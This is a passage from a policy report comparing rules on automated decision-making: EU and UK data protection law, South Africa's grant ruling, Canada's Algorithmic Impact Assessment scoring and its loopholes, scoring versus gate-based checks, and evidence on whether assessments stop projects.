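The number of recipients fell from 16 million to 5.6 million by 2022, although the government estimated that the grant was meant for about 18.3 million people. Some of the 12.7 million who didn't receive it may have found work or never applied, so the gap doesn't show how many people were wrongly refused. But the government should have investigated such a large gap before cutting the grant's budget by billions of rand.

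In January 2025 the court declared several of the regulations unconstitutional and invalid, including those that authorised the automated bank and database checks. It found that the online-only process affected the rights to equality and social security. The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal scheduled the hearing for 25 August 2026.

Gaffley stresses that automated decisions are not inherently unlawful in South Africa. The ruling is still a warning for Europe, because regulations had authorised these checks. Authorisation by law is one of the EU's three exceptions, so a legislature there can permit a harmful system.

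The deposit rule also shows a possible gap in the British guidance. Under the ICO's draft, software does not make a decision if it only applies a simple rule that a person has set, such as which payment cards a shop accepts. An agency could argue that "any deposit counts as income" is such a rule. That argument would be weak because the software has to examine someone's bank account to apply the rule, but the final guidance could explicitly rule it out.

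### Prohibition or permission

The EU and British designs give people similar rights once software has decided. They differ mainly in what an organisation has to establish before it starts:

| | EU: prohibition with exceptions | UK: permission with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| What the organisation must establish first | Automation is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or each person has explicitly consented | It has a lawful basis for using the data, and an extra justification if the data are sensitive |
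| What it avoids by adding a meaningful reviewer | The prohibition and the safeguards | The safeguards, and the limits on sensitive data |
| If nobody complains | The decision is still unlawful unless an exception applies | The decision is lawful if the safeguards are in place |

Neither design requires the organisation to prove that its system does less harm than the present process. Other duties in data protection law cover accuracy and risk, but a lender whose model is wrong about 1% of applicants faces the same threshold as one whose model is wrong about 20%. The threshold also gives no protection to people harmed by a decision that properly involved a reviewer. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) points out in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* that many discrimination risks are similar whether a decision is fully or partly automated.

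Both designs give organisations an incentive to add a reviewer who changes nothing, but the incentive is stronger under a prohibition. Suppose no exception covers the benefits agency. Paying officers to decide all 200,000 renewals properly would cost €4.0 million a year. Paying five reviewers to approve each one in 2.25 minutes, without properly deciding it, would cost about €490,000, so the agency could save about €3.5 million a year.

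If the law permitted automated decisions, the agency could admit that software decides and provide a person for anyone who asks. This would cost €160,000 if 4% of claimants asked, which is the share who appealed after reviews of their disability benefit. The agency would then have no financial reason to pretend that a person makes every decision.

However, a permission helps mainly the people who use their rights. In the earlier example, appeals corrected only 540 of the 4,500 payments that the system wrongly stopped, whereas a genuine review of every stop could correct them all. A prohibition therefore protects people better if regulators can tell real reviewers from nominal ones, but a permission may be better if they can't. The SCHUFA ruling helps the EU with this, because a score that staff nearly always follow can count as the decision even when an employee signs it.

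There is little evidence on which design works better. The UK's design has been in force for only ten months, too short to show whether people use the safeguards or succeed when they do. The employers whose recruitment probably lacked meaningful human involvement spoke to the ICO before the change, when the old restriction still applied. This suggests that a prohibition doesn't reliably keep a person in the decision, although some employers may have misunderstood the law.

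## Official assessments that combine the tests, and whether they stop projects

The main test in European and British data protection law is whether software made a significant decision alone. Canada's scored questionnaire for federal departments combines several tests, with questions about severity, reversibility, data and the people affected.

An early proposal for such assessments, *Algorithmic Impact Assessments Report* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018), recommended a process similar to an environmental impact assessment that would help communities determine "where – or if" public agencies may use algorithms. Canada's version instead mostly sets the conditions under which a department may go ahead.

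### How Canada scores a project

Under the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a department completes the questionnaire when it begins designing a system and again before launch. As of May 2026, there are 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points:

| Area | Questions | Maximum points | What the questions cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | Reasons for automating, effects on disabled people, whether someone could exploit the system |
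| System | 9 | 17 | What it can do and who built it |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | Whether it can explain its outputs and whether it keeps learning |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | The type of decision |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | Effects on rights, health and income, how long they last and whether they are reversible |
| Data | 16 | 55 | Use of personal information, security, accuracy and bias |

Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover how the department manages those risks, for instance by consulting outsiders or keeping an audit trail.

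The risk score, as a percentage of 169, places the project in one of four levels. A separate directive then sets the safeguards for each level. The government amended that directive in June 2025, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. The requirements below come from the proposal for that amendment, the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024):

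| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0–25% | 26–50% | 51–75% | 76–100% |
| Likely impact | Little or none, brief | Moderate, short-term | High, hard to reverse | Very high, irreversible |
| Outside review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Explanation | A published general description | Also reasons for anyone refused | As level II | As level II |
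| Final decision | Software may make it | Software may make it | A person must make it | A person must make it |
| Approval | The senior official responsible | The senior official responsible | The head of the department | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

The 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* already required a person to make the final decision at levels III and IV. It required no special approval for systems at levels I and II. The proposal made a senior official responsible for approving those systems, and required departments to record complaints and each time staff override the system.

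Unlike Singapore's matrix, the Canadian tool connects every rating to specific duties, but no score rules out a project. Even a system that scored 100% could go ahead if two outside reviewers examined it, a person made each final decision and the ministers approved it.

These duties could still discourage a department. In the running example, a level III rating would require officers to decide every renewal, which would remove most of the benefits agency's expected saving. Because level III starts at a score of 51%, the agency's managers would have a strong reason to prefer a score of 50%.

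### The 15% deduction

Suppose the agency's system scores 90 risk points. That is 53% of 169, which puts it in level III.

If a project earns at least 80% of the 77 points for mitigating risks, the department deducts 15% from its risk score to get the "current score". A project needs 62 points to qualify and gets no deduction with 61. With the deduction, the agency's 90 points would become 76.5, or 45%, which is in the range for level II, where software may make the final decision.

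It isn't entirely clear that the lower score counts. The official guidance bases the level on the project's "score percentage" without specifying which score, and it also warns that carrying out the directive's safeguards "does not alter the impact level". These statements are probably compatible. On the most natural reading, the questionnaire gives credit for measures the department reports in its answers, but the department can't lower its level afterwards by doing what that level requires. The current score would then determine the level. If the original score does instead, the agency's system stays in level III.

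If a project qualifies for the deduction and its original score is between about 51% and 59%, the answer determines whether a person must make the final decision. A department with a project in that range should ask the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which maintains the tool, before planning to automate the final decision.

If the deduction does lower the level, it can give credit for safeguards that help only after a mistake. A good appeals process may reduce the harm of a wrongly stopped benefit. An audit trail may help the agency find the mistake later, but the family still goes without the money in the meantime. Neither seems a good reason to remove the officer who might have prevented the mistake.

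### How a severe harm can get a moderate score

The data questions are worth slightly more than the impact questions. A project with the worst possible answers to all 20 impact questions would get 52 points for them, or 31% of the total. Adding the maximum 8 points for the type of decision would bring it to 36%, still in level II. It would need about 26 more points from the other areas to reach level III.

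A real project with such severe effects would probably get those points, because it would likely use personal information and serve vulnerable people. But the example shows that no single answer in the tool, however alarming, is enough to require a human to make the decision.

Not knowing an answer also lowers the score, because the guidance tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know. If the agency's team could not answer questions that would have added 10 of its 90 points, its score would fall to 80 points, or 47%, and the project would drop to level II.

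This rule is understandable at the start of a project, when nobody knows much about the system, and the second assessment should fill the gaps. But a team that never investigates keeps the lower score. Giving unknown answers the highest score would be safer, because finding out the answers could then lower the team's score but never raise it.

### A published assessment at level I

Canada's employment insurance programme pays people who have lost their jobs. When new information about a claim arrives, such as a corrected record from an employer, the programme may have to recalculate the benefit. About 300,000 recalculations arise each year, and there were more than 1.7 million during the pandemic.

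Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* describes a machine-learning model for reducing the backlog. For each old claim, the model predicts whether a recalculation would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. The department can then close the cases where the model predicts no change, and officers can concentrate on the rest.

The project scored 30 risk points, which put it in level I. The department used version 0.10.0 of the tool, which had different questions and a different maximum score, so it would be misleading to treat the result as 30 out of today's maximum of 169.

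Of the 30 points, 18 came from questions about data, such as whether the model uses personal information or connects to other IT systems. Seven questions about the effects of the decision added only one point each, because the department rated the effects as reversible, brief and of little or no importance.

The department's reasons for those ratings are weak. It gave the same two sentences for six answers, including those on why the effects would be brief and why they would hardly touch people's rights, equality or privacy. The sentences describe how the model would reduce the backlog and free officers for more important cases, but not what happens to someone whose claim the model gets wrong.

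The answer about economic harm is more specific. The worst case is that someone is due a higher benefit and the model predicts no change. The department reported that the model correctly identifies unchanged claims 90% of the time, which could mean either of two things:

- Of the claims that the model labels as unchanged, 90% really are. If the department closed 100,000 of these, it would close 10,000 wrongly, and some of those people would be owed money.
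- Of the claims that really are unchanged, the model finds 90%. In that case, the figure doesn't show how many claims the department would close wrongly.

Staff check a random sample of the claims that the model predicts will stay the same, and an officer recalculates a claim if the claimant asks about their file. But claimants who don't know they are owed money have little reason to ask. Level I required no outside review, so no independent expert had to find out what the 90% meant.

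Two other answers seem to contradict each other. The department answered in the risk section that the system connects to other IT systems, but it earned a point in the mitigation section for saying that it keeps the information in a closed system with no connection to any other. It also classed the project as partial automation that supports an officer, although an officer may never look at a claim that the department closes because of the model's prediction.

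The model may still be worth using, because people who are owed money could be waiting behind thousands of recalculations that would change nothing. Outsiders can notice these problems only because Canada publishes the answers, which most companies would not do.

### Points and gates

When an assessment adds up points, several mild answers can offset an alarming one. The alternative is a gate, a condition that a project must meet whatever its other merits.

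In April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which requires US federal agencies to stop using high-impact AI that does not comply with a set of minimum practices. An agency's chief AI officer can waive individual practices, so the strength of the rule depends partly on how often these officers grant waivers.

Lavi (2026), in *The Pre-Action Legitimacy Gap in AI Systems*, gives a short proof that a points system and a gate are not equivalent. A points system allows an action when:

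w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₘxₘ ≥ threshold

Each x is a signal in favour of acting, and each w is that signal's weight. A gate allows the action only if every required condition holds. The points system allows the action even when a required condition fails, if the other signals are strong enough to reach the threshold on their own.

Lavi's example is a platform deciding whether to suspend a user's account. Suppose each of four signals is worth up to 25 points, and the platform suspends anyone who reaches 70. A user gets 20 points for repeated flags, 20 for resembling known abusers, 20 for the model's confidence and 15 for past suspicious activity. The total is 75, so the platform suspends the account, even if nobody has checked whether an intruder was using the user's device. If the platform made that check a gate, it would have to investigate before suspending the account.

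A points system can work like a gate only if failing the condition loses a project more points than it can make up elsewhere. Lavi doesn't specify which conditions organisations should require, and tests the idea only on this hypothetical case.

Gates have disadvantages too. When one answer can end a project, the team has a strong incentive to give the answer that lets the project continue. A badly chosen condition can also block a useful system. If the benefits agency required software never to stop a payment wrongly, no realistic system would pass, even one that made far fewer mistakes than the officers. Gates work best for conditions that a project can reasonably meet and that no saving should outweigh, such as having legal authority for the decision.

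### The "When Not to Automate" protocol

Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026), in *When Not to Automate*, propose a series of gates for deciding whether a company should automate a job or task at all. The three researchers work at the AI lab of the bank Santander, but the protocol is not the bank's official policy. A proposal goes through five gates in order and stops at the first one it fails:

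| Gate | What it must show | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Net benefit | Automation saves at least 15% | Keep the human role |
| Tacit knowledge | The risk of losing experience that is hard to write down scores below 0.70 | Keep the human role |
| Resilience | The risk of being unable to cope with failures scores below 0.70 | Keep the human role |
| Regulation | Exposure to rules on human oversight scores below 0.70 | AI acts and a person supervises |
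| Trust | The risk of losing the trust of customers and staff scores below 0.70 | AI assists and a person decides |

A proposal that passes all five then faces a combined check:

combined score = 0.30 × knowledge + 0.25 × resilience + 0.30 × regulation + 0.15 × trust

If the result is 0.60 or more, a person must supervise. A role that scores 0.65 on all four risks would pass every gate but fail this check, so the check catches several moderate risks that occur together.

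The researchers apply the protocol to four invented roles. Automation would save 50% in each case, so a company that considered only cost would automate all four:

| Role | Deciding score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Entering invoices | Combined score of 0.10 | Automate |
| Sorting urgent software failures | Resilience 0.82: there is no manual fallback, and five other systems depend on the role | Keep the human role |
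| Coaching managers | Trust 0.83: managers expect to talk to a person | AI assists the coach |
| Approving major software designs | Knowledge 0.80: 80% of cases are exceptions, and the work takes ten years of experience | Keep the human role |

These outcomes seem sensible. However, the protocol still adds points inside each gate, so the problem that Lavi describes returns. The score for regulation is:

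0.4 × consequences + 0.4 × jurisdiction + 0.2 × cost of restoring human oversight

In the paper's example, a British loan approval scores 1.00, 0.91 and 0.40 on these three parts. The total is 0.85, so a person must supervise. If the decision concerned a welfare benefit instead and everything else stayed the same, the score for consequences would fall to 0.44, because the formula gives extra points for credit decisions. The total would fall to 0.62 and the proposal would pass, even though regulation would still require human involvement. A separate yes-or-no gate for legal requirements would prevent this.

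Severity has a similarly limited effect on the knowledge gate. The impact of an error and the number of tasks that depend on the role can together add at most 0.30 to the gate's score, so even a critical error can't stop a project at this gate unless the job is also hard to learn or write down. The default settings are meant for financial services. The researchers expect other sectors to change them, and a benefits agency should.

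The protocol also checks whole processes, because automating several steps that are each safe to automate can leave nobody who knows how to do the work. It gives a warning when software handles steps that take up at least 80% of the working time. Suppose a loan process has five equally long steps. Automating four of them reaches 80%, but it doesn't trigger the warning if regulation requires a person to be involved in the fifth. That exception seems lenient, given how often reviewers accept a system's wrong answers.

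Nobody has shown that the protocol leads to better decisions. The researchers mention pilots in five jurisdictions and are comparing the protocol with past automation decisions, but they have no results yet. They set the weights and thresholds by agreement within the lab. Raising the deciding thresholds by 14% would not change any of the four outcomes, which shows that the outcomes are fairly stable but not that they are right.

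They also haven't measured whether two people would rate the same role alike on questions such as its effect on morale. They acknowledge that a company could adjust the settings until the protocol approved what it already wanted to do. Their remedy is to keep a signed and dated record of every change.

### What happens in practice

Canada's immigration department uses software to sort visitor visa applications. Like the department's work-permit software, it can approve an applicant's eligibility but cannot refuse anyone. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) examined the published assessment, which put the system in level II and rated its effect on rights and freedoms as "little to no impact". Only nine of the 65 risk questions asked for a long written answer, which left little room to explain how the system works in practice.

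Experts at the National Research Council also reviewed the system. They praised its simple model for being transparent but recommended trying more complex ones. The department kept using a simple model because it was easier to explain. The review mainly covered how the department built the model, not how officers make decisions, so it was useful for checking the design but unlikely to establish whether the department should sort applications this way.

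Das, Tamura and colleagues compared the assessment with 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums about immigration to Canada. About 5% of the posts were in groups specifically about visitor visas. One applicant had seen the official waiting time rise from around 210 days to over 390. Another was pregnant and wanted her parents with her for the birth, but the department had already refused them once.

The Reddit posts show why a delay can matter a great deal to an applicant, even if an officer eventually makes the right decision. They don't show that the software caused any delay or refusal, and it may have made some decisions faster. People who post on Reddit are also not a representative sample of applicants.

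Many government systems have no published assessment. In November 2025, Canada released a register of 409 AI systems at 42 federal institutions. Das, Tessono and colleagues found that 44% of the systems were in development, 39% were in use, and few entries had a completed assessment (*Bureaucratic Silences*, 2026). They also cite a Western University project that found published government assessments for only 4% of 303 automated tools, or about 12.

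That 4% doesn't measure how many departments break the rules, because the directive applies only to systems that make or support decisions affecting someone's rights, privileges or interests. About 86% of the systems in the federal register are for government employees, and many only search, translate or summarise documents. To find the missing assessments, an outsider would have to work out which of the other tools the directive covers.

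Departments can also disagree with outsiders about what needs an assessment. Since 2018, immigration officers have used a tool called Chinook to view applications in a simplified form. It does not appear in the register under that name. The department maintains that Chinook is an Excel-based tool, not AI, and makes no decisions. But the Government of Canada's directive also covers systems that only assist an officer, so Chinook may need an assessment even if the department's description is correct.

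The form may influence what people worry about. Johnson and Heidari (2023), in *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*, asked 38 university students to assess one of two imaginary AI products, using a form from Canada, the US government or Microsoft. Half the students changed their minds about which value was most urgent to protect. Average concern about generative AI rose from 4.00 to 4.32 out of 5, and average excitement fell from 4.11 to 3.94.

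Students also tended to notice the harms that their form mentioned. Only the US form asked about children, and several students who used it became concerned about children. Five of those who used Microsoft's form listed stereotyping as a top concern, but nobody who used the other forms did. An organisation's choice of form therefore partly determines which harms its staff will look for.

The study was a small exercise in a single 80-minute class, and it had no comparison group that discussed the products without a form. The students had no budget to protect and no manager waiting for approval. The study suggests that an assessment can make people more cautious, but not that a department would cancel a project as a result.

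### How often an assessment ends a project

Canada's public records can't show how often an assessment ends a project. A department must publish its final assessment before a system goes into use, so there may be no public record of a project it abandons after the first assessment. The register includes systems in development, but if an entry later disappeared, that alone would not show why.

No assessment before launch stopped any of the systems behind the worst failures described so far. The pressure to stop them came instead from the Solicitor-General's advice on Robodebt, a court ruling in South Africa and a federal lawsuit in Michigan.

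Publicly known cancellations are the cases in which early checks failed or never took place. Suppose departments propose 100 systems, and assessments persuade them to drop ten. Lawsuits and press reports later end three of the remaining 90. Someone counting only the publicly known cancellations would find three and credit none to an assessment, even though assessments had stopped ten projects.

The opposite mistake is possible too, since a department might drop a project for lack of money and later credit its careful assessment. Counting only cancellations would also miss cases where an assessment improves a project without ending it, for instance by persuading managers to leave refusals to officers.

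Canada could measure all this fairly easily. Departments already have to complete a first assessment early in the design phase. They could report all of these assessments, including those for projects they later abandoned, along with what they changed and why they abandoned any project. The Government of Canada's 2024 proposal included an annual public summary of what departments report, which could include the number of abandoned projects.
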